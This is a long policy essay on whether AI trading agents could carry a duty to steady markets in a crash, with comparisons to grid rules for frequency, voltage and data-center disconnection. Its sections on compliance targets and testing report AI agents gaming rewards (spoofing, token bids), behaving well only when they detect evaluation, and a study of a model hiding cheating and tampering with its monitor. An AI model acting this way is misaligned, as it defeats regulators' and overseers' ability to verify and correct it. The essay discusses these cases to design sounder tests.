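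Respondents told ESMA that losses in such markets were many orders of magnitude larger than any fee incentive. FESE (2021), the federation of European stock exchanges, also thought adverse selection made every incentive too small. Exchanges and dealers have an interest in lighter rules, but the earlier comparison of Nasdaq's rebates with a dealer's losses in a crash supports their claim.

ESMA recommended dropping the distinction between normal and stressed conditions and letting exchanges decide when to offer incentives. It also wanted to exempt government bonds, because banks known as primary dealers already promise government debt offices that they will quote prices for these bonds. ESMA acknowledged that its proposals would make some of the rules less demanding.

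No known revision of the 2017 regulation has followed. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the rules on how exchanges operate from MiFID II to its companion regulation, MiFIR, and putting significant exchanges under ESMA's direct supervision (Regulation Tomorrow, *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision*, 2025). This could change who checks the exchanges' agreements with market makers, but it wouldn't by itself make those agreements stricter.

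### Exceptions that apply in a crash

The European duty to quote lapses in five kinds of exceptional circumstances:

- Extreme volatility triggers safeguards such as trading halts for most of the instruments in one segment of the exchange.
- War, a strike, civil unrest or cyber sabotage breaks out.
- Trading becomes disorderly, and there is evidence of delays, many erroneous orders or too little capacity at the exchange.
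- The firm can't manage its risks prudently because of a technical fault, a problem with its capital or collateral, or a ban on short selling that prevents it from hedging.
- For bonds and other instruments that are not shares, a regulator has suspended the rules on publishing quotes because liquidity has fallen too low.

The list is exhaustive and deliberately leaves out planned news, so a firm can't stop quoting just because a central bank is about to announce its interest rate.

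The last exception removes the duty because liquidity has disappeared. The first exception is narrower than it looks. On 24 August 2015, trading in many American exchange-traded funds broke down, but 80% of the country's exchange-traded products had no halts, so a market segment made up of all of them would not have qualified for it.

The exception for a firm's own problems is the most worrying. Market makers who held back that morning blamed suspicious data, internal risk limits and restrictions on short selling, all of which resemble items on this list. An exchange must publicly announce the other exceptional circumstances, but each firm can decide for itself when this one applies. In a crash, firms could therefore exempt themselves one by one without any announcement.

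Some exception for lack of capital is unavoidable, but the regulation doesn't require a firm to keep spare capital for its market making. A firm that sets aside little capital therefore qualifies for the exception sooner than a prudent competitor and has a lighter duty.

AI agents would make the exception for technical faults harder to apply. If an agent cancels its quotes because prices look unlike anything in its training data, its owner could call this a malfunction. In an unprecedented crash, every owner could do the same. A rule could excuse only faults outside the agent, such as a broken data feed, and require a simpler backup program to take over quoting whenever the agent stops.

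### American attempts to bind fast traders

American regulators considered a similar duty before the flash crash. In its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* of January 2010, the SEC asked for views on possible reforms, including whether the fast trading firms that had replaced the specialists should take on some of the specialists' obligations. When the SEC banned stub quotes that November, its chairman, Mary Schapiro, said it was still looking at "other potential obligations for market participants".

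In February 2011 a committee advising the SEC and the CFTC on the flash crash recommended that the SEC consider incentives or rules to encourage firms with market-making strategies to quote regularly at prices reasonably related to the market. It also suggested paying more for liquidity when it is scarce, much as some electricity companies charge more at peak hours. Neither idea led to a general duty on fast traders.

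In February 2024 the SEC adopted a rule to widen the legal definition of a dealer. A firm would have had to register if it regularly showed interest in trading near the best prices on both sides of the market, or if it earned its revenue mainly from spreads or from exchanges' payments for supplying liquidity. Registration would have brought capital requirements and inspections, but no obligation to buy in a crash. Associations representing investment funds and crypto businesses sued, and in November 2024 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, finding that the SEC had exceeded its legal authority. The SEC dropped its appeal in early 2025.

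The SEC thus failed even to make these firms register. The ruling doesn't stop Congress from enacting a stabilizing duty or exchanges from writing one into their own rules, as NYSE did for DMMs. But a regulator that wanted to impose a duty on AI agents because of how they trade would have a much stronger legal basis with a new statute. ESMA and the Commission didn't have this problem because European legislators had put the duty into MiFID II itself.

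### Who answers for an AI agent's trades

A duty on an AI agent could fall on the company that developed its model, the trading firm that deploys it, the broker that passes on its orders, or the customer who switched it on.

European regulators mostly hold the trading firm responsible. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) states that a firm using another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules on algorithmic trading. A firm that lets clients send orders straight to an exchange through its systems must make sure that those clients comply too. If such a client is not a regulated investment firm, the firm providing access is solely responsible.

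ESMA also defines algorithmic trading broadly. If a computer chose the price, quantity or timing of an order, the trading is algorithmic even when a person approves the order. An investment firm whose AI agent makes markets on a European exchange can therefore already have a duty to quote under MiFID II, although that law doesn't mention AI. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it doesn't class algorithmic trading as high-risk, but the Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year.

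*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), from the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, proposes that every agent able to place or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. Any agent that another agent creates would inherit its creator's regulatory status. Otherwise an agent with a duty not to sell into a falling market could create another without the duty and have that one sell.

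In the United States, the question is still open. The broker Robinhood lets customers connect another company's AI agent to a dedicated account and, if they wish, let it trade without their approval of each order. According to Husch Blackwell lawyers writing on LexBlog, Robinhood's terms treat the agent's decisions as the customer's own but don't settle what the broker or the agent's developer might owe under securities law.

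Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) reports that eight members of the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC in June. They asked what protections exist and warned that agents using similar models might trade alike and increase volatility. *Industry warns CFTC against rushing to regulate AI for trading* reports that a CFTC vote on a plan for AI work did not go ahead amid industry calls to avoid duplicating other agencies' rules.

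The American lawyers also point out that many offenses, including spoofing, depend on what the trader intended, which is hard to establish when software made the decision. A stabilizing duty avoids this problem if it is defined by quotes and trades. An exchange can check whether an agent bid for 1,000 shares at $9.90 without having to establish intent.

Holding someone responsible for an agent's trades doesn't give them the means to steady a market. Suppose 100,000 customers of one broker each have $5,000 in an account that an agent manages. If the agents all sell a fifth of their holdings after the same headline, they put $100 million of shares on the market. No customer has the money to buy those shares, or even knows that the others are selling. The broker can see the sales and slow them down, but it may not have spare capital to buy the shares. The developer knows how it trained the model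 but not how each customer uses it. Only a firm that trades with its own capital can both control an agent and fund its purchases.

### What an agent learns from a compliance target

A developer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning has to build the duty into the agent's reward function, and the agent may find a way to earn the reward without fulfilling the duty. The AFM calls this "specification gaming". Its example is an agent that learns to spoof because fake buy orders raise the price at which it sells.

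An agent may also learn to leave a crash without any defect in its target. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, describe a typical reward for trading agents,

*R* = *r*/*σ*,

where *r* is the return and *σ* is its volatility. They note that this reward makes an agent reduce its exposure when volatility rises. If exposure falls in proportion, an agent that holds 1,000 shares when the price typically moves 1% a day will hold only 250 when it moves 4%. It sells three-quarters of its shares as the market becomes turbulent.

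Adding a penalty for leaving the market doesn't necessarily solve this. If honest market making through a crash would cost the agent $350,000, as in the earlier example, and the fine for withdrawing is $50,000, the agent withdraws. If the regulator raises the fine to $1 million, the agent stays, but it can comply by bidding for 100 shares at $9.19, on which it can lose at most $919. Unless the rule also requires a reasonable price and quantity, a bigger fine leads the agent to post token bids instead of withdrawing.

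Human dealers also exploit loopholes. Some met their duty to quote with stub quotes, which were priced so far from the market that they were not meant to trade. But an agent can try millions of strategies in a simulator, and its owner may not realize that it has found a loophole. Rule-makers could train agents the same way to minimize the cost of complying with a draft rule, then fix the loopholes they find before the rule takes effect.

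### What tests before deployment can show

European firms already have to stress test their trading systems, but the current test mainly measures capacity. A system must cope with twice the highest volume of messages or trades it handled in the previous six months. An agent could pass this test even if it would cancel all its quotes in the first second of a crash.

A test for a stabilizing duty would have to measure behavior. The tester could make the price in a simulated market fall from $10 to $9 and record how many shares the agent bought and how long it kept them. In some runs, the fall should reflect bad news and never reverse. The mix of other traders should also vary, since whether the agents in Aldridge's model followed trends depended on that mix. The AFM suggests a related test for what it calls synchronicity, which is whether several models react to stress in the same way and reinforce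 one another.

Replaying famous crashes is of limited use as a test. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, so the model may recognize the pattern of prices. It could then buy at 2:45 p.m. because its training data shows that the market recovered by 3:08. Changing the names, dates and price levels would help, but invented crashes are safer.

The AFM warns that models sometimes comply because they detect that they are being evaluated. It also describes a study by the AI company Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, hid what it was doing, and tried to change the code that monitored it. The study doesn't show how often trading agents would do such things, but a regulator can't rule them out. An agent may also behave differently in a test without detecting it, because simulated prices never react to its orders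 and real prices do.

Regulators can partly check simulated tests against small real price falls, which happen often. Suppose an agent buys 5,000 shares on average when a simulated price drops 2%, but only 500 when a real price does. A regulator should then ignore the agent's good result in a simulated drop of 20%. Similar buying in both small drops would support that result, but less strongly than a mismatch undermines it, because the agent might still behave differently in a large real drop.

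Test results also go out of date. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to think about retesting after they retrain a model or replace a supplier or data feed, and it warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change. If each weekly update lowers the largest holding an agent will accept by 2%, no single update looks important, but the limit falls by 41% in half a year. The AFM is similarly concerned that later training may weaken earlier safeguards, and wants regulators to watch how models behave in live markets.

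### Measuring an agent's trades during a fall

A market maker's presence is the easiest thing to measure in a live market, but its quotes are useful only if others can trade against them. Some exchanges briefly delay incoming orders but let market makers cancel their quotes without that delay. In 2021, ESMA questioned whether a market maker that can cancel before a trade happens is meeting its quoting obligation.

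Counting purchases can also mislead, though it seems better. In this example, the price falls from $10.00 by ten cents a minute, and three agents keep quotes in the order book throughout. A plus sign means an agent bought shares, and a minus sign means it sold them.

| Minute | Price at the end | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9.90 | 0 | 0 | −4,000 |
| 2 | $9.80 | +1,000 | +2,000 | +1,000 |
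| 3 | $9.70 | +1,000 | −2,000 | +1,000 |
| 4 | $9.60 | +1,000 | +2,000 | +1,000 |
| 5 | $9.50 | +1,000 | −2,000 | +1,000 |
| Net purchases | | +4,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent bought 4,000 shares after the first minute, but over the whole period only A absorbed any selling. B resold everything it bought, much like the fast traders in 2010. C bought back as many shares as it had sold in the first minute, and that sale may have started the fall, as with Goldstein's speculators. A regulator therefore has to subtract sales from purchases and include trades made before the price drops.

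Even A's record could be misleading if A sold futures at the same time, because it would have passed the selling on to another market. The European regulation requires firms to flag the quotes they post under a market-making agreement so that the exchange can recognize them. But a firm could buy through flagged quotes and sell through ordinary orders, so the measure has to include both kinds of trading, as well as trading in related markets. Statistics for the whole market, such as the order of returns, can't replace records of each firm's trades because they don't identify who bought.

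An agent that does its duty may also set off safety controls. European rules require firms to have what ESMA calls hard blocks, which stop orders above certain limits and which traders can't override on their own. Firms must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat the same strategy before it stops. An agent that buys 1,000 shares a minute in a falling market looks a lot like a broken program. In August 2015, some firms' systems stopped bidding after reaching such limits.

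A firm with a stabilizing duty would therefore need a second set of limits for crashes, agreed in advance with its risk and compliance staff. Someone other than the agent should decide when to use them. ESMA already expects both the responsible trader and an independent risk team to monitor algorithms in real time, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary of the briefing. The people who could make that decision should therefore already be watching.

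### Logs and replays after a withdrawal

If an agent stops buying halfway through a crash, investigators have to find out whether it had a valid excuse. The AFM wants firms to record at least model versions, retraining, changes to the objective and human interventions. To reconstruct a decision, investigators would also need the data the agent received and the contents of its memory, which attackers can corrupt.

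With those records, they could run the same version of the agent on the same data many times, since many language models choose partly at random and a single run proves little. If the agent cancels its bids in 950 of 1,000 runs, withdrawal was its normal response to that situation. If it cancels them in 30, the withdrawal was a rare outcome, though the firm may still be responsible for using an agent that withdraws 3% of the time.

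Replays can also test a firm's excuse for its agent's withdrawal. If the firm blames a faulty data feed, investigators can repair the feed in the replay and leave everything else unchanged. If the agent still withdraws, the fault did not cause its decision. Investigators could test a claimed shortage of capital the same way, by giving the agent another $1 million. No one could replay the decisions specialists made in 1987, so the Brady Commission could only infer why they held back.

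Investigators can use a replay to explain the agent's decision, but not to determine how far prices would have fallen if the agent had stayed, because a replay can't recreate how other traders would have reacted. Asking the agent for its reasons can't replace a replay. The AFM warns that language models can leave out relevant details or rationalize questionable actions, and it would not accept their output as evidence unless a person had reviewed it and could trace it to the source data.

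If the agent runs on another company's model, that company may have withdrawn the version needed for a replay by the time an investigation begins. ESMA expects firms' contracts to give them access to an outsourced algorithm's data, test documents and records. For a stabilizing duty to be enforceable, those contracts would also have to let investigators run withdrawn versions of the model.

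## Stabilizing duties on machines in electricity grids

Power plants already have a stabilizing duty, and it is much more precise than a market maker's. A formula sets how much each plant must change its output for a disturbance of a given size, and automatic controls make the change within seconds, without anyone's approval. This usually works, but automatic equipment on grids has also made some disturbances worse, or nearly done so.

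### How droop control works

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment. If a large power plant fails, the other generators suddenly have to deliver more power than their engines are putting in. They slow down, and the frequency of the current falls with them. Frequency therefore measures the balance of the whole grid, and a reading above North America's normal 60 cycles per second (60 Hz) means supply exceeds demand.

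A governor is a device that changes a plant's output when the grid's frequency changes. Its most important setting is the droop, which is the change in frequency that would take the plant from zero to full output. A droop of 5% means 5% of 60 Hz, or 3 Hz, so when the frequency falls by 0.3 Hz, the governor raises output by a tenth of the plant's capacity. A governor also has a deadband, a narrow range around 60 Hz in which it does nothing.

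The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission in the United States. Its Order 842, *Essential Reliability Services and the Evolving Bulk-Power System* (2018), requires new plants to have a droop of no more than 5% and a deadband of no more than 0.036 Hz on either side of 60 Hz.

Suppose the frequency drops to 59.90 Hz. That is 0.10 Hz too low, of which the deadband covers the first 0.036 Hz. The governor responds to the remaining 0.064 Hz, so a 500 MW plant with spare capacity adds

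500 × 0.064 / 3 ≈ 10.7 MW.

The response starts from zero at the edge of the deadband, as the order requires. A governor that did nothing within 0.036 Hz of 60 Hz and then responded to the full deviation would add 16.7 MW at 59.90 Hz, but its output would jump by 6 MW as soon as the frequency left the deadband.

Every plant on the grid measures almost the same frequency and responds in proportion to its size, so the plants share the correction without communicating. Droop only stops the frequency from falling further. Slower controls, which the grid operator coordinates centrally, bring it back to 60 Hz.

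How far the frequency falls depends on how many plants respond. The table shows this for a grid with 100,000 MW of plants that suddenly loses 1,000 MW of supply, assuming that the responding plants have enough spare capacity and that demand doesn't change.

| Share of capacity that responds | Extra output from a responding 500 MW plant | Frequency settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 MW | 59.93 Hz |
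| 30% | 17 MW | 59.86 Hz |
| 10% | 50 MW | 59.66 Hz |

In much of the eastern United States, automatic switches start cutting off customers at about 59.5 Hz to save the rest of the grid. The scenario in the last row comes uncomfortably close to that level, and it is plausible. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, surveyed plant owners in 2010 and found that only about 30% of plants on the eastern grid responded to changes in frequency and only about 10% kept up their response.

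### A duty without headroom or payment

Before Order 842, most American plant owners could decide whether their governors would respond, and some disabled them. In other plants the governor responded, but a second control system soon cancelled the response to keep the plant at its scheduled output.

The order requires a new plant to respond immediately and keep responding until the frequency is back inside the deadband. Its owner may not program in a delay or let other controls block the governor, except for reasons such as a mechanical fault or a physical limit on energy. An owner that takes a governor out of service must immediately notify the grid operator, give the reason and estimate when it will be back. This is stricter than the European rule for market makers, which lets a firm excuse itself without an announcement.

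But FERC didn't require plants to keep headroom. A 500 MW plant that is already producing 495 MW complies with the order even though it can add only 5 MW at 59.90 Hz, and so does one producing 500 MW, which can add nothing.

Nor did FERC require anyone to pay for the response. It gave several reasons:

- The equipment costs very little, and no commenter showed otherwise.
- The large cost is headroom, which the order doesn't demand.
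- Small reliability costs are part of the general cost of doing business.
- A market in frequency response would need complex software and precise meters, which might cost more than they saved.

Some plant owners and other companies objected. San Diego Gas & Electric, a California utility, told FERC that "uncompensated costs are at the root of poor historical performance". Others argued that buying the same response through a market, from batteries or existing plants, could cost less than getting it from every new plant.

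A hypothetical example with plausible numbers suggests that FERC was right that the main cost comes from holding capacity back. Supplying an extra 10.7 MW for five minutes takes less than one megawatt-hour of electricity, worth about $44 at $50 per megawatt-hour. A plant that held back 25 MW all year, forgoing $20 of profit on each megawatt-hour, would lose almost $4.4 million.

FERC's defense is still a little circular, since part of its reason for not paying for the service is that it doesn't guarantee the service will be available. Other rules have to ensure that: NERC's standards make the organizations that balance each area responsible for having enough total response, and FERC allows specific payments for more expensive services such as reserves. So each plant must have working equipment, while the balancing organizations make sure that enough plants have room to use it. A market rule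 modeled on Order 842 alone would require firms to install software that buys in a crash but not to keep any money available for the purchases.

The order also exempts nuclear plants and most plants that existed when it took effect. FERC exempted existing plants largely because refitting them could be expensive. Germany had already carried out such refits.

### Solar panels that would have switched off together

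From the mid-2000s, German rules required solar installations on local networks to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz, slightly above Europe's normal 50 Hz. A high frequency could mean that a local network had separated from the main grid, and a generator still running there could endanger repair crews and equipment. At first, solar panels supplied so little of the country's power that their shared threshold hardly mattered.

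By 2011, Germany had well over 10,000 MW of solar panels on local networks. Their inverters, the devices that convert direct current to alternating current, followed the rule to disconnect when the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. If that had happened on a sunny day, the grid could have lost most of this supply within a fraction of a second. The whole continental European grid kept about 3,000 MW of fast reserves, enough to cover the loss of two large nuclear reactors. A slight surplus of power would have turned into a shortage several times larger than those reserves could cover.

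Reducing supply is the right response when the frequency is too high, but it was a mistake to have every inverter cut its output from 100% to zero at the same frequency. Newer German inverters reduce their output gradually above 50.2 Hz, at a rate of 40% per hertz. At 50.3 Hz, 10,000 MW of solar power therefore falls by 400 MW.

Engineers found the problem before it caused a blackout, but correcting it took years. In 2012 a German ordinance required network operators to have more than 300,000 existing installations adjusted, with a final deadline at the end of 2014. Some older inverters could only switch off at a fixed frequency, so technicians set them to switch off at different frequencies from one another. Electricity customers paid for the work through network charges and the renewable energy surcharge. Varying the settings was also the most effective single change in Kohli's simulation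 of AI agents' selling rules.

### Voltage control in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33 p.m., mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, summarizes a 49-expert investigation in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, poor voltage control and generator disconnections. It was Europe's first known blackout in which rising voltage caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further.

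Unlike frequency, voltage differs from place to place, so equipment has to control it locally. A power plant can lower the voltage nearby by absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth along the lines without delivering energy.

In Spain, Operating Procedure 7.4 required conventional plants, such as gas, nuclear and large hydroelectric ones, to adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed, but wind and solar farms generally kept theirs at a fixed proportion of their output. Suppose a solar farm produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 50 MW because electricity prices have dropped, it absorbs only 10 units, and the voltage rises. When the voltage is already too high, the farm makes the problem worse even though it is following its instructions.

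pv Europe's *Insufficient voltage control decisive Iberian blackout* relays a statement from solar and renewable energy associations that the law did not allow renewables to take part in voltage control at the time. These associations had an interest in saying so, but their complaint fits the rules. The duty applied to one group of machines while another group was taking over the work, much as NYSE's specialists kept their duties while trading moved to firms that had none. On a sunny spring day, few of the conventional plants needed to run.

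Who failed to deliver is more disputed. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said its daily planning always assumed that every plant would meet its obligations, and it blamed conventional plants for absorbing too little reactive power. But Red Eléctrica had also decided how many of those plants to keep available, and a Spanish government inquiry criticized both its planning and the plants' performance. The expert panel's conclusion concerned the system as a whole. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research center UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that the key phenomenon was "the non-effectiveness of voltage control within the Spanish power system".

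The panel also found that more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning machines to a change in speed, would not have prevented the system's collapse. This weakens the popular explanation that Spain had too many solar panels and too few traditional generators. The outcome depended on whether the running machines controlled the voltage.

As the voltage rose, generators disconnected to protect themselves. Each one that had been absorbing reactive power stopped doing so, which raised the voltage further and caused others to disconnect. Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that the rules let generators switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts, too close to normal operating voltages. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost about 25,600 MW of generation and Portugal 5,900 MW in a cascade of about 90 seconds. Portugal regained full supply shortly after midnight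 and Spain at four in the morning.

On 12 June 2025, Spain revised Procedure 7.4 so that renewables could help control voltage, though pv Europe reported that the change would take several more months to implement. Red Eléctrica has asked for a voltage control service that covers all types of generation. The expert panel recommended better monitoring and clearer requirements for reactive power.

### Data centers that disconnected to protect themselves

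A machine that uses power can also destabilize a grid by disconnecting from it. On 10 July 2024, data centers in northern Virginia that were drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected at nearly the same time. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces this to two automatic systems that both worked as designed.

At about 7 p.m. a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line within 42 thousandths of a second. They then reconnected it several times, because many faults clear by themselves and a quick retry restores the line. This fault was permanent, so each retry caused another short circuit. Six short circuits occurred in 82 seconds, and each briefly cut the voltage nearby to between 25% and 40% of normal.

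Data centers have batteries to power their computers through such dips, and many return to the grid automatically afterwards. But some were set to switch to their backup supply after three dips within a minute and stay on it until a person reconnected them to the grid. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

With less demand, the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it. Neither change was dangerous, but NERC pointed out that grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants, not of large customers.

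A bigger disconnection followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, another line failed and about 2,970 MW of data centers disconnected. This raised the voltage too high for a second group of about 1,100 MW, which then disconnected too. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. By protecting itself, the first group gave the second a reason to disconnect, much as market makers who withdraw in a crash give others a reason to withdraw. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

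Each data center had a sensible reason to disconnect, since its owner would bear the cost of damaged computers or interrupted work and got nothing for staying on the grid. A ride-through requirement obliges equipment to stay connected through disturbances within stated limits. It is the grid's version of a duty to stay present, and it does not require the equipment to supply extra power.

At first, NERC's standards did not cover data centers, so American regulators had nothing to enforce. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued six days before the July disconnection, ordered NERC to file the first mandatory standards by 31 December 2026. Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reported in October that the standards would apply to sites of 50 MW or more with a high-voltage connection.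 NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) lists their main subjects, which include studies before a site connects, the data it must share, and how its protective equipment works with the grid's.

This first set leaves out ride-through, which PJM expects NERC to cover in 2027. PJM (2026) announced that on 16 November it had asked FERC to approve its own ride-through requirements, which would start on 16 January 2027. New sites of 50 MW or more would have to meet them to connect, and existing sites would get at least a year to comply. PJM believes these requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event. That seems likely, because the grid's own equipment had cleared the fault normally and the data centers did not need to disconnect.

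NERC also sent its standards to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). Both sets of rules are still proposals, more than two years after the first large disconnection.

### Why prices are harder to stabilize than frequency

Frequency is about the easiest thing that anyone could be asked to stabilize. Voltage is harder, and a share price is harder still.

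| | Frequency | Voltage | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 50 or 60 Hz | A known range | Unknown at the time |
| Where to act | Almost anywhere on the grid | Near the problem | Any market that is still linked to the others |
| Response to a fall | Generate more or use less | Supply reactive power | Buy, unless the fall is justified |

When frequency on a 60 Hz grid falls to 59.90 Hz, a governor is always right to raise a power plant's output, whereas a market maker that buys as prices fall may be resisting a justified decline. The plant also has no better-informed counterparty, so it has nothing like a dealer's losses from adverse selection. Its extra output is limited by its capacity and is used as soon as it reaches the grid, while a dealer's purchases may lose value for weeks.

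Checking compliance is simpler too. If a 500 MW plant had 50 MW to spare at 59.90 Hz, its meter should show about 10.7 MW of extra output, and an inspector doesn't have to judge whether more was "reasonably practicable". But the check requires adequate measurements. FERC's order cites a warning that checking performance within a minute may require special meters. According to Digital Substation, investigators of the Iberian blackout could not fully reconstruct the oscillations because the grid had too few of the instruments that record them.

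Grid regulators also have a stronger threat than securities regulators do. A plant that won't accept Order 842's conditions can't connect under the standard agreement, and without a connection it has no business. An American market maker can escape its duties by giving up its registration.

Yet the German inverters were dangerous even though their signal was clear, the direction of the needed correction was known, and they followed their rule exactly. The rule did not account for what would happen when hundreds of thousands of machines followed it at once. The data centers' counting rule had the same flaw. Neither mistake came from uncertainty about the right level, so a market could have both problems even if the correct price of every share were known.

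### Artificial intelligence in grid control

None of these failures required AI. A simple counting rule took 1,260 MW off the Virginia grid, though some of the affected computers may have been running AI models.

Most grids use AI to help with forecasts and schedules, but not for the fastest controls. Machine-learning models predict demand, wind and sunshine, and battery owners use such software to decide when to charge and what prices to bid. RTE, the French transmission operator, has run competitions in which AI agents manage simulated networks. Governors and protective switches mostly follow fixed rules, which engineers can test thoroughly in advance. Droop control is such a short formula that a language model could improve it little, and a model that took several seconds to answer would be too slow.

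Order 842 would already apply to a new plant that used AI in place of a governor, because the order defines the equipment as "the required hardware and/or software" that senses frequency and adjusts output on its own. The plant's owner would have to meet the same limits on droop and deadband whatever software the plant used.

AI is more likely to control the plant's schedule, which was the source of the problem in 2010. An agent rewarded for keeping to the most profitable output might treat the governor's extra 10.7 MW as an error and remove it. This would violate the order, which forbids any other control from blocking the governor's response. An inspector could detect the violation from the meter alone, without examining the agent's reasoning.

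An agent has more discretion with a battery. Each new battery's connection agreement sets a minimum and a maximum charge, and the battery has to respond to changes in grid frequency only when its charge is between them. Suppose the minimum is 20%. An agent can sell electricity until the battery reaches 20% at seven in the evening, when prices are high and the grid is under strain. If a power plant fails at half past seven, the owner can comply without supplying any electricity, because the agent has already sold what the battery would have had to provide.

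The largest gap in the rules is among customers. Order 842 covers generators and batteries, and the proposed rules for data centers start at 50 MW. A company whose AI agent manages 500,000 car chargers of 7 kW each controls up to 3,500 MW, nearly as much as left PJM's grid in July 2026, but each charger is far below the threshold. If the agent stopped them all when the price of electricity passed a certain level, it would repeat the German mistake on the demand side. With the droop and deadband of Order 842, the same chargers would reduce their use by about 75 MW at 59.90 Hz, which their owners would hardly notice.

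## Which duty, if any, AI agents should carry

A car charger can draw slightly less power during a shortage at almost no cost to its owner, but a trading agent that buys shares in a crash could lose its owner a great deal of money. Anyone who writes a stabilizing duty for agents therefore has to decide whose money the agents should risk. Central bankers have begun to discuss what agents should do in a crash, but not who would pay for it.

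### What central bankers have said

In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank conference in June, Breeden (2026) raised two possibilities. Agents' objective functions, the formulas that score their results, might include public policy aims. Or markets might need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented both as questions for the Bank's simulation work, not as proposals.

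A kill switch would stop agents from trading, while a policy aim in their objective function would keep them trading in a more helpful way. Breeden did not specify what that aim would be. The objective could reward an agent for buying during a fall, penalize it for selling during one, or only penalize it for breaking the rules against market abuse. Only the reward for buying resembles an affirmative obligation.

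Seers's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reads the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. In April, Breeden had told members of Parliament that the Bank was not taking a "wait-and-see" approach and would test for herding among agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The FCA seems less keen on detailed new rules. Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* quotes the FCA's chief executive as saying that in some areas "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore".

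Jonathan Hall, a former trader on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had discussed the problem two years earlier in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He imagined two trading agents. "Val" works out what an asset is worth, and "Flo" predicts what other traders will do. Val could make markets brittle, because firms would converge on the most profitable design and stop funding the alternatives. Flo might learn that instability offers the biggest profits and start to amplify shocks, though nobody would notice this tendency on an ordinary day. Goldstein's planning algorithms have since learned something similar in a simulated market.

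Hall wanted firms to give such agents stop-loss limits, keep a kill switch, and test them alongside other agents in simulated markets. He also suggested training them on a "constitution", written principles that a model uses to judge its own output. Regulators or exchanges could require the constitution to include their rule book, although he wasn't sure this was necessary, since managers are already responsible for their algorithms.

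None of Hall's proposals would make an agent buy in a falling market. But an agent trained on a rule book would learn the duties in it, so a designated market maker's agent trained on NYSE's Rule 104 would learn the affirmative obligation too. Hall's stop-loss limits could add to the selling, because they protect the firm by making its agent sell after a loss. Hall warned that similar stop-loss practices can make traders sell together.

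In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

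The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has focused on individual firms. The consultation version of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) offered 12 practices as a "menu" and said they were not meant to set an international standard. The final version followed in October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the practices, which include clear accountability, testing, human oversight and checks on outside suppliers. None of the 12, as listed there, involves steadying a market.

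These practices should make each agent more reliable, but the Financial Policy Committee is also worried about what reliable agents might do together. The industry was nervous even about voluntary practices, and GFMA, an association of large financial firms, asked the FSB to keep them principles-based rather than prescriptive (GFMA, 2026). A duty to buy in a crash would be far more prescriptive than any of these practices.

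### The case for binding agents in advance

In October 1987 some specialists apparently still had money but stopped buying. A program has no career or savings to worry about, so if its owner sets it to buy 1,000 shares at every ten-cent step down, it will buy at $9.10 just as it did at $9.90.

Regulators can also test software before they rely on it. An exchange can run an agent through a thousand simulated crashes in an afternoon and reject it if it withdraws from the market too often, which NYSE could not do with a specialist before assigning him a stock.

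The best argument is that the owner can make a binding commitment before a crash. If the exchange holds the money for the purchases and locks the agent's settings while the market is open, the owner can't withdraw when prices plunge, even if it badly wants to. Other traders know this, so they have less reason to rush to sell before the bids disappear. Deposit insurance prevents bank runs in much the same way, often without paying out anything. A binding commitment would also help in Aldridge's model, where no market maker will return alone, although all of them would profit from returning together.

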